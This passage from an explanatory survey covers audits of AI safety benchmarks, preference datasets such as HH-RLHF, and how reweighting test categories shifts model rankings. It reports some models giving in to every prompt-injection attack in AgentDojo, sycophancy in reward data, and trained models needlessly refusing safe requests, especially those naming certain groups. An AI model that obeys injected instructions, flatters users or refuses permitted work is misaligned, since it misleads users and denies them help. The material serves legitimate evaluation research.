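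Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to four environments from each of three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers plainly harmful requests, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of external tools. The table gives each benchmark's average uncovered rate over its four environments.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
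| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The paper claims that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered. The uncovered rate averaged about 31%, but individual rates ranged from 5.6% to 78%, and all 12 rates for AgentHarm were below 20%. SafeAudit found a higher uncovered rate than two simpler ways of generating test cases in 31 of the 36 comparisons, so planning the workflow first seems to help.

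The 500 cases are deliberately difficult. The model is instructed to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block in step 1, and to write requests that pressure the agent to skip its own checks in step 2. The mix of cases doesn't measure how often such situations arise, so an uncovered rate of 60% doesn't mean that a benchmark misses 60% of the dangerous situations an agent will meet.

The rate also depends on the agent. It was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini but 9.8% for GPT-5 with requests for the email environment of Agent-SafetyBench. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates to stronger safety training and a better ability to apply rules to new situations. Some cases that count as uncovered for a weaker model may therefore involve a rule that the benchmark supplied but the model failed to apply.

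A separate check gives more direct evidence of gaps. Chen and colleagues classified each remaining unsafe case by what went wrong, at which step and in what kind of situation. In most environments, more than half of these cases differed from every benchmark case on at least one of those points. They have released their code, so benchmark builders can use the procedure to find and add missing cases.

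### Claims that are broader than the test

A benchmark with gaps misleads people only if they think it covers more than it does. BenchRisk, a scoring system from October 2025, covers the ways this and other misunderstandings can arise. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark could give its users faulty information for a decision. They also identified 196 measures that would make these problems less likely or less serious.

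BenchRisk awards a benchmark points for reducing a problem's risk, which is its severity multiplied by its likelihood. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1. Restricting access lowers the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. The points contribute to scores out of 100 on five aspects of reliability, including how well the test covers what it claims to cover.

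None of the 26 benchmarks scored above 59 on coverage. Sixteen had no safeguard against defining a task too broadly to cover reasonably well. McGregor and colleagues point out that any benchmark's developers could solve this by narrowing its stated scope to match its prompts.

A benchmark can score well on coverage and still do poorly on other aspects. RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models continue a text offensively, tied for the top coverage score of 59 but got zero for longevity, which measures how long a benchmark's results stay trustworthy. Published tests generally did poorly on longevity because developers can train on them.

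The points are based on experts' estimates of severity and likelihood. Five of the researchers assessed BBQ separately, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.53. A BenchRisk author also helped create AILuminate, the benchmark with the highest average. McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark builders to replace these first scores with their own assessments and have set up a public process for corrections and new entries. Builders know their tests better than outsiders do, but they won't have to provide evidence for what they report.

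### When the audit is wrong

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, kept a record of the mistakes they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small language models. Their July 2026 paper concerns a different kind of audit, in which researchers edit test questions to see whether scores change when the meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording does. They describe five kinds of mistake that readers couldn't have detected from the published numbers:

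- **Edits that never reached the model.** The researchers changed the labels on answer options, but the scoring program for TruthfulQA and BBQ ignored the change every time.
- **Unreadable answers.** On TruthfulQA, a program could interpret only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong.
- **Faulty scoring.** A score of 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, looked like excellent fairness. The program had in fact treated the stereotypical sentence in each pair as the correct answer.
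- **Wrong margins of error.** One calculation treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated, although they belong in pairs.
- **A measure that didn't suit the test.** On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when a person's social group changes. A measure that rewards change makes such a model look as if the test has failed.

One of the scoring errors arose while the researchers were fixing an earlier mistake. They recommend that auditors publish a log of the errors they find and how much each one changes the results. Their evidence is a single case study, and they don't claim that it applies to other kinds of audit.

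A reversed score could, however, explain a strange result from agent benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement about which models were safest. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.10. Two of the four benchmarks test prompt injection. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in to 100% of the attacks on one of them, AgentDojo, and to none on the other.

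The researchers' explanation is that very capable models follow all instructions, including an attacker's. They also note that models rank in a similar order across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the order would be just as consistent if the program had recorded resisted attacks as successful. Reversing the AgentDojo scores in the published table raises Kendall's W to roughly 0.5, so the finding that safety benchmarks disagree depends largely on the AgentDojo column. Reading a few AgentDojo transcripts would show whether the models had obeyed the attackers.

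## Audits of preference datasets

The choice of prompts also matters in training, because the mix of prompts in a preference dataset affects the reward model and, through it, the language model. An audit of the dataset must cover the candidate answers and the judges as well as the prompts.

### How the mix reaches a trained model

Lambert writes a reward model's training loss as an average over the *n* comparisons in the dataset, so it splits by category just as a benchmark score does:

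$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P_i = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

Here $P_i$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model gives to the judge's choice in comparison *i*, and $L_k$ is the average loss in category *k*. The dataset's composition affects the loss through $w_k$, the share of comparisons in category *k*.

Suppose every comparison sets a refusal against an answer, and a share *w* of the requests are harmful. Judges always prefer the refusal when the request is harmful and the answer when it isn't. A reward model that can't distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones must assign the same probability *P* to the refusal winning on every prompt. Its loss is −*w* ln *P* − (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *P*), which is smallest when *P* = *w*. If 27% of the requests are harmful, the reward model gives refusals a 27% chance of winning on every prompt, and a language model trained on its scores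 will learn to answer harmful requests too. A reward model that can distinguish them can score refusals high on harmful requests and low on ordinary ones, so the shares matter much less.

About 27% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, come from deliberate attacks, and the other 73% come from requests for help. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To test how much the mix matters, they trained reward models on mixes ranging from all help requests to all attacks, in steps of ten percentage points, always with 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

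Larger models were less sensitive to the mix of help requests and attacks, perhaps because they were better at telling the two apart. When the researchers gave attacks ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on help requests fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

A category missing from a benchmark has no effect on the score, but a reward model still scores answers in categories missing from its training data. It generalizes from the categories it was trained on, and the resulting scores can be worse than random guesses. However, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict unusually strongly. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the training data, large reward models did as well on both tasks as before.

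Developers also choose prompts for the next stage, reinforcement learning. At one point, Bai and colleagues' models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had overemphasized harmlessness, because a model can score well on an attack prompt just by refusing. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of help requests during reinforcement learning.

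### How three datasets gathered their prompts

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic paid crowd workers to talk to its models. Some asked for help with any text-based task, and others tried to provoke harmful replies. At each turn the worker saw two answers and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one if they were attacking the model. Early in the project about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so their interests must have influenced its topics. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes Anthropic's attack task, says that workers chose topics within their own risk tolerance. This protected them but probably left the most distressing topics under-represented.

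Anthropic later used a model to write more attacks. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports 42,496 attacks written by people and 140,335 written by a model given a few examples. The model therefore wrote more than three-quarters of the collection, and it may have repeated the topics in its examples.

The prompts on Chatbot Arena depend on who visits the site and why.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is meant to capture disagreements between people with different values. It contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each conversation starts with either a preset prompt or one the annotator writes, and the annotator writes every later prompt. According to *PLURAL* (2026), which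 introduces another dataset about values, annotators writing their own first prompts were told to pick a topic that was important to them or represented their values, such as religion, family or politics. Chatbot Arena doesn't give its users this instruction.

### Two audits from 2024

Two audits in 2024 examined HH-RLHF, which researchers had already used to train more than 200 models. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant et al., 2024) studied which human values HH-RLHF and two other training datasets express. The team drew up seven groups of values from journals of philosophy, ethics and technology studies. Five researchers labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF texts by hand, and the team used these labels to train a small language model to label all three datasets. People checked 500 of the model's labels and judged 84% correct. The table gives the two largest groups and the smallest.

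| Value | HH-RLHF, labelled by hand | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Seeking information | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The chosen and rejected columns are almost identical, which suggests that the labels describe what people asked about rather than what judges rewarded. For example, a question about the largest branch of the military counts as wisdom and knowledge, and a request for help buying a slave counts as justice and rights. The labelling model also processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation differ only in the last reply, so this limit may often have cut off the part that differed. For WebGPT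 Comparisons, a set of questions with competing answers, the researchers labelled each question together with one of its answers, whether or not judges had preferred that answer.

*Value Imprint* is therefore better evidence about the mix of topics than about judges' values. The smallest shares are also unreliable. Justice and rights account for about eight of the 19,578 WebGPT items, and a model that mislabels 16% of items could easily add or miss that many. But even if the true number were several times higher, a reward model would have few examples of what people prefer on these subjects.

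*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) compares the two parts of HH-RLHF, help requests and attacks. The help requests are often about cooking, history or holidays, while the attacks are often about digital piracy, relationships or alcohol. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the attacks, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the help requests. A model could therefore learn to treat the name of a religious group as a sign of an attack.

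The researchers also read about 4,200 of the answers that counted as the harmless choice. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with little or no previous safety training. They used the help requests alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and safe requests that may look unsafe.

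| Model | Requests | Trained on help requests only | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Safe | 0.1% refused | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Adding the attacks led to needless refusals, more often for some groups than for others. On safe requests that named a group of people, GPT-2 Large trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the group was African Americans and 20% when the word was "older". Filtering out the identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every group.

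It is less clear how much of the overall problem came from identity terms. Filtering reduced needless refusals in two of the three models but reduced refusals of unsafe requests in all three. For GPT-2 Large, both rates fell by a similar amount, so the model may simply have become less likely to refuse any request. The program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it would also count an apology for not understanding the question. Some of the needless refusals may therefore be failures that the models learned from the 44.5% of answers that were harmless only because the model that wrote them had failed.

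Both audits describe data from 2022, and the refusal rates come from models far weaker than current ones. Lambert notes in the September 2026 edition that no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that many teams now use judgments from AI instead. Outsiders therefore can't repeat these audits on the data behind the leading models. More recent work on public datasets has examined which answers judges prefer and which answers they had to choose from.

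### Agreement with users in three datasets

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A common explanation is that judges prefer agreeable answers, so reward models learn to reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment.

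They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 41,787 in which the user made a claim. An example can contain more than one kind of claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The agreement gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

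| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a claim | 18,064 | 12,759 | 10,964 |
| Contain factual claims | 91.7% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| Contain moral or interpersonal claims | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
| Contain claims about how users see themselves | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
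| Agreement gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Judges slightly preferred agreeable answers. In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, judges chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

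Agreement is also often appropriate, because the user's claim may be valid. Counting only inappropriate agreement reduced the gap to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The grading model seems reliable enough for this purpose. It matched the majority view of three people on 275 of 299 test items and was stricter than they were on the other 24. The results count against the idea that judges generally reward flattery, though Chatbot Arena's gap of 23.4 points on invalid moral claims is a clear exception.

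The mix of claims could still cause sycophancy. If most claims in a dataset are valid, judges will often be right to prefer agreement, but a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest checking and reweighting the data by type of claim. They didn't train models on the judges' choices, so they haven't shown that it happens.

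The mix of claims doesn't fully explain why the datasets differ. If it did, the gap for any one kind of claim would be about the same in all three. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have nearly the same gap on valid factual claims, but Community Alignment's is ten points smaller. Community Alignment also has the smallest gap in all seven combinations of validity and subject for which the study gives figures from all three datasets. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, because the gap in Community Alignment's English conversations was only 0.7 points. The judges, their instructions or the candidate answers must account for some of the difference.

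### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers test reward models on benchmarks too. Each test item has a prompt and two answers, and the reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. The mix of items in the test affects which reward model, and which training dataset, looks best.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written answers and AI judgments, gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning, and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety. The same datasets led at every training sample size, and 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Since no dataset led in all three categories, an overall ranking depends on how much each category counts.

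Random mistakes by judges mattered less than the choice of dataset. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of comparisons, and in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy on held-out data. The arithmetic suggests why. If judges prefer an answer with probability *q* and a share *p* of the labels are then swapped, the answer wins with probability

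$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p$$

With *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.3, this is 0.66. The reward model becomes less confident, but it still ranks the same answer first if fewer than half the labels are swapped. A tendency that all the judges share, such as a liking for flattery, doesn't cancel out this way.

The percentages also make the losses look a little smaller than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. In the worst result, Llama 2 7B kept 79% of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its best was 70%, it fell to about 55%.

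Shen and colleagues didn't train language models with these reward models, so their results can't show whether a reward model with a better RewardBench score produces a better language model, or which category weights would best predict that.

### Separating prompts from judges

To find out whether prompts or judges are responsible for what a model learns, researchers need to change one and keep the other fixed. Bai and colleagues' experiment with help requests and attacks changed both. Given a request for burglary advice, a worker asked for the more helpful answer might choose a detailed plan, while a worker asked for the more harmful answer would choose the same plan, which training would treat as the worse answer. The worse-than-chance results may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the prompts. The comparison of agreement gaps in three datasets has a similar problem, because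 the prompts, judges, instructions and candidate answers all differ.

The filtering experiment by Chehbouni and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of prompts, since the remaining comparisons keep their original judgments. But filtering also made the dataset smaller and may have changed the balance between attacks and help requests. A stricter test would compare the results with those from randomly removing as many prompts of each kind as the filter did.

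In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so differences between their choices can't come from the prompts. HH-RLHF has one judge per prompt, so an unusual choice could reflect either the prompt or the person. Who judged probably mattered considerably there, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

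Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the judge's criteria in a separate experiment. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 30,823 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, with another language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, the judge used one rubric that emphasised the value and another that favoured its opposite. Models trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second kind. Criteria can therefore affect sycophancy even when the prompts stay the same. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

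The candidate answers also limit which preferences a dataset can record. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if all the candidates are secular, nobody can choose a religious reply. With ordinary sampling, only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

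They then tested what models could learn from each kind of candidate answer, using the same automated judge and the same prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. Models fine-tuned on the ordinary candidates hardly moved towards the values the judge was told to favour, and beat their original versions only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on the more diverse candidates won about 70% to 90% of the time. PRISM already had prompts on suitable subjects, so an audit of its prompts alone would have missed the problem.

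Lambert also raises the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers. People may be more inclined to reward agreement with a claim they made themselves. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the writer is also the judge. Community Alignment has both preset and annotator-written prompts, so researchers could compare the agreement gap on the two sets if they matched the prompts by type of claim.

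## Experiments that change the mix and keep the models fixed

The effect of the prompt mix is easier to isolate in test scores than in preference datasets, because when a preference dataset changes, the prompts, judges and candidate answers usually change together. Once researchers have a model's grade on every prompt, they can reweight the categories or draw new test sets from the same pool without running the model again. The models, their answers and the grades stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the mix, apart from chance differences in which prompts are drawn.

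### Four mixes of the same questions

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports an experiment with 15 open-weight models, 32,954 English questions and 21,541 Korean ones. The researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, matched to MixEval's mix of subjects, and matched to Chatbot Arena's. They repeated each method 100 times to average out chance variation between draws.

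On average, a model's accuracy differed between its best and worst mix by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. (The paper's table of English scores gives about 3.7 for English.) Much of this difference came from all the models' scores rising or falling together. When the researchers switched from random to stratified sets in English, 14 of the 15 models lost between 2.5 and 5.3 points. A shared drop like this makes the test look harder but barely changes how the models rank.

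The models' ranking changed less than their scores. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and in both languages, switching between any two of the four mixes changed the order of at most about six pairs. Qwen3-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first with all four mixes in Korean and three in English. With Chatbot Arena's mix in English, the smaller Qwen3-30B scored higher, at 74.4% to 72.7%.

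The paper also reports a much larger change in order between Science and Art & Sports, where 31 pairs (29.5%) swap. Going from a test made up entirely of science to one made up entirely of art and sport is a far bigger change than switching between two general-purpose mixes. The paper also reports statistically significant rank differences in just over half of its comparisons between mixes. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because with 100 simulated sets for each mix, even small shifts can pass a significance test.

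Changing the mix is most likely to reverse the order of two models when their overall scores are close. Among pairs of models within five points of each other in English, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median gap on individual subjects was 4.70. Qwen3-Next beat Qwen3-30B by 5.2 points on art and sport and lost by 9.6 on technology. Its lead in the random sets was 0.8 points, so moving about 5% of the weight from art and sport to technology would cancel it.

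Even the "technology" category mixes different kinds of questions. Qwen3-30B's advantage in it seems to come mainly from questions labelled artificial intelligence, where it scored 87.5% and Qwen3-Next scored 51.8%. On coding questions, Qwen3-Next was slightly ahead. A buyer who wanted help with coding could choose the wrong model by relying on the technology score.

### Choosing a model for a legal chatbot

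The researchers also built test sets for particular uses. For an English legal chatbot, they averaged the scores on three equally weighted groups of questions: law, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next with 69.8%, although Qwen3-Next had ranked first on the general stratified sets. The researchers conclude that a general ranking doesn't necessarily identify the best model for a specific use.

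That conclusion is reasonable, but the example also shows that the leading model depends on how the use is defined. On the law questions alone, Qwen3-30B came fifth with 63.8%, and Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, came first with 67.7%. Qwen3-30B won largely because of the reasoning group, where it beat Qwen3-Next by 74.4% to 68.2%, and that group doesn't seem to have been limited to legal problems. Three defensible mixes therefore produce three different leaders. A law firm would still have to decide how much general reasoning should count compared with knowledge of the law.

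A tailored test doesn't always change the winner. For a guide to Korean traditional arts, Qwen3-Next stayed in first place, although two of the other models in the top five changed.

### Redundant tests as hidden weight

An evaluator can also change the mix without meaning to, by including two tests that measure nearly the same thing. *BenchScope* (March 2026) gives an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests with equal weight. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, ranked the 4,576 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. If *b* stands for the result they share, and the two tests have similar spreads, the average is approximately

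$$S \approx \frac{b + b + s_3 + s_4 + s_5 + s_6}{6} = \frac{1}{3}\,b + \frac{1}{6}\,(s_3 + s_4 + s_5 + s_6)$$

Whatever the two tests have in common gets a third of the weight, although the published weights are all one sixth.

Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the overall ranking. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap order is (1 − τ)/2, or about 2.7% here. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A tau close to 1 is weak evidence that the best model is still the same, because only a tiny fraction of the ten million pairs involve the leader.

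The researchers then drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests. How often the leading model changed depended on how far they let each weight differ from one sixth.

| Typical distance of a weight from 16.7% (standard deviation) | Leader changes |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% of draws |
| 7 points | 19% |
| 14 points | 38% |
| 29 points | 63% |

The paper's headline figure of 38% comes from treating every possible set of weights as equally likely. Some of those sets almost ignore one or two tests, and few evaluators would choose them. The first two rows are a better guide for people who broadly agree that all six tests matter. The leaderboard also contained many variants of the same models, so a new leader may have been a close relative of the old one. Still, the equal-weight leader came 441st on MATH, a test of mathematics problems, so the average would have been a poor guide for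 a buyer who cared mostly about mathematics.

### Whether duplicates should count

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, argued that adding a copy of a test should not change anyone's rating, a requirement that the plain average fails. They proposed Nash averaging, which sets the weights of the tests through a two-player game. One player picks a model and wants a high score, while the other picks a test and wants a low one. The weights are the probabilities with which the second player picks each test at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy. A copy gives that player no new option, so the original and the copy together get only the weight that the original had. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

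The choice of averaging method affected a prominent claim at the time, that AI outperformed humans on Atari video games. Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to the Atari results and found that humans tied with the best AI systems. They concluded that AI had not yet been shown to outperform humans on the games as a whole.

But the equilibrium can produce weights that nobody would choose. Suppose the company with two assistants treats coding, writing and crises as three tests. A scores 80, 60 and 99 on them, and B scores 82, 60 and 50. The second player always picks writing, because the first player could answer any other choice by picking A and scoring more than 60. Writing therefore gets all the weight, and A and B tie even though A scores much higher on crises.

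*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may assess models on just a few tests even when many are available, and that a method that ignores copies has no way to give an important test more weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes another method that ignores copies, and stresses the advantage that evaluators can include all their data without first deciding what is redundant.

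Whether to ignore the copies depends on why they are there. Ignoring a second test corrects an accident if the builder didn't notice that it resembled the first, but ignoring extra emergency cases overrides a value judgment if the builder added them because emergencies matter more. A high correlation also doesn't prove that two tests are copies. *BenchScope* warns that they may measure different abilities that current models happen to gain together. An evaluator who drops one of them would not notice if later models gained one ability without the other.

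Replacing duplicate tests with more varied ones can also make a benchmark's ranking less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking.

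For example, suppose model A beats model B on one task and B beats A on another, so their average ranks are equal. Then a weak model, C, is added, which comes last on the first task but between B and A on the second. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.5, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. If A had beaten B on both tasks, adding C could not have put B ahead.

The trivial changes in this research include adding weak models and changing the metric in ways that shouldn't matter, according to *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation based on the research. These changes don't reweight the tasks, so the trade-off between breadth and stability is indirect evidence about new weights. It suggests that evaluators who broaden a benchmark should expect its overall ranking to become more fragile, because that ranking is a compromise between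 tasks that disagree.

### Random weights on single prompts

In an earlier study, Ailem and colleagues examined four individual benchmarks, with between 8 and 14 models on each. To test whether the prompts were independent, they shuffled each model's results among the prompts while keeping its average the same. The real results had more structure than the shuffled ones, with groups of prompts that the same models tended to pass or fail. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, similar wording didn't explain these groups. People's notes on why a model had failed explained them better, and some of those notes mentioned arithmetic.

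The researchers then gave every prompt a random weight and repeated this 100,000 times. A model's accuracy could change by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and by up to 3% on the fourth, which tests summaries of news articles. The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the weightings. On the news summaries, almost no pair of models ever swapped.

These figures probably reflect chance more than composition. When more than a thousand prompts each get an independent random weight, the high and low weights within any topic largely cancel out, so the topic's total weight barely moves. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* prompts correctly, the standard deviation of its reweighted accuracy is

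$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+1}}$$

For a model with 60% accuracy on ANLI's 1,200 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 points. The most extreme of 100,000 draws would be about six points above or below the original score, so a range of about ten points is unsurprising. Two models that swap places in half the draws are too close for the test to separate.

Another part of the study comes closer to changing the mix of prompts. The researchers grouped prompts by which models passed them, then either kept one prompt from each group or gave the prompts in a group unequal weights. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. But keeping one prompt per group also makes the test much smaller, so some of that movement may be noise too.

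### A medical ranking that mostly holds

The best evidence for stable rankings comes from *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on how urgently a person needs medical care. There were four possible answers, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The cases came from five sources. For the 527 cases with one clear answer, the researchers removed each source in turn and recalculated the ranking. They also tried weighting the four levels of urgency equally.

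Claude Opus 4.7 came first and Llama 3.3 70B last every time. In three of the five removals, no model moved more than one place. But those three sources supplied only 19, 34 and 44 of the 527 cases, so removing any of them could hardly have changed the ranking much. Removing either of the two large sources is a better test. HealthBench supplied 250 cases, about three-quarters of them emergencies, and patients' Reddit posts supplied 180.

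Without the Reddit posts, GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth. According to the published accuracies for each source, its own score fell only from 78.0% to about 77.8%, but five models that had been just below it each gained several points. With all the cases included, the models in third to sixth place were within two points of one another, so small differences decided their order. Claude Opus 4.7 kept first place, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from six points to less than one.

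Scores moved more than ranks here as well. Removing HealthBench lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 63.0% to about 49.5%, the largest change in the study. Equal weighting lowered every model's score because models tend to do well on emergencies, whose weight fell from about half to a quarter. If a hospital required 60% accuracy, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pass only if the test included HealthBench. Linzmayer and colleagues therefore describe the overall accuracy as a summary of their particular mix of cases, not of the patients a model would be used for.

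### When the order holds

The studies agree better than their headline figures suggest. The table puts them on one scale, the share of model pairs that swap order.

| Change to the mix | Pairs that swap | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| AcuityBench without any one of its three small sources | 2% | Same |
| Open LLM Leaderboard without MMLU-Pro | 3% | Falls to fourth |
| BenchHub, between any two of the four mixes | Up to about 6% | Changes in English, not in Korean |
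| AcuityBench without HealthBench | 8% | Same |
| AcuityBench with equal weight for each level of urgency | 9% | Same |
| AcuityBench without the Reddit posts | 12% | Same |
| Open LLM Leaderboard with the least representative four of its six tests | 12% | Not reported |
| BenchHub, from science only to art and sport only | 30% | Changes |

Moderate changes to the mix reverse the order of about 2% to 12% of model pairs. Whether a particular pair reverses depends on the size of the lead, how much the lead varies between categories, and how far the mix moves. Multiplying the last two gives the limit from the SWE-bench example, and a lead larger than that limit can't be reversed.

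When the categories all measure the same ability, one model's lead over another varies little between categories, so the mix hardly matters. *BenchScope* found an average correlation of 0.95 between the rankings on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, so giving more weight to history than to chemistry would change the overall ranking little.

How well two tests agree also depends on which models take them. *BenchScope* derives a useful formula for this. If two scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, their equal-weight average has the same correlation with each of them:

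$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Any other pair of positive weights would give a score that correlates less well with one of the two tests than the average does. Across the whole leaderboard, scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, had a correlation of about 0.5, so their average would have a correlation of 0.87 with each. Larger models were generally better at both. In a selection of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation between the two tests was −0.64, and the formula gives a correlation of only 0.42 between the average and each test. The weights would matter a great deal to a buyer choosing among those models.

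The strongest models on the leaderboard also differed from one another in more ways than the models just below them did. *BenchScope*'s estimate of the number of independent signals in the six scores fell to 1.40 among upper-middle models and rose to 2.52 among the best. The researchers suggest that leading developers train for different strengths. A change of mix is therefore most likely to matter at the top of a ranking, which gets the most attention and where leads are often small.

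### What reweighting can't test

Giving more weight to a category doesn't add evidence about it. Suppose the company has 70 coding prompts, 30 writing prompts and three crisis prompts, and decides to weight the three categories equally. If grades vary about as much in each category, the number of equally weighted prompts that would give as precise a score is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{9}{\frac{1}{70} + \frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{3}} \approx 24$$

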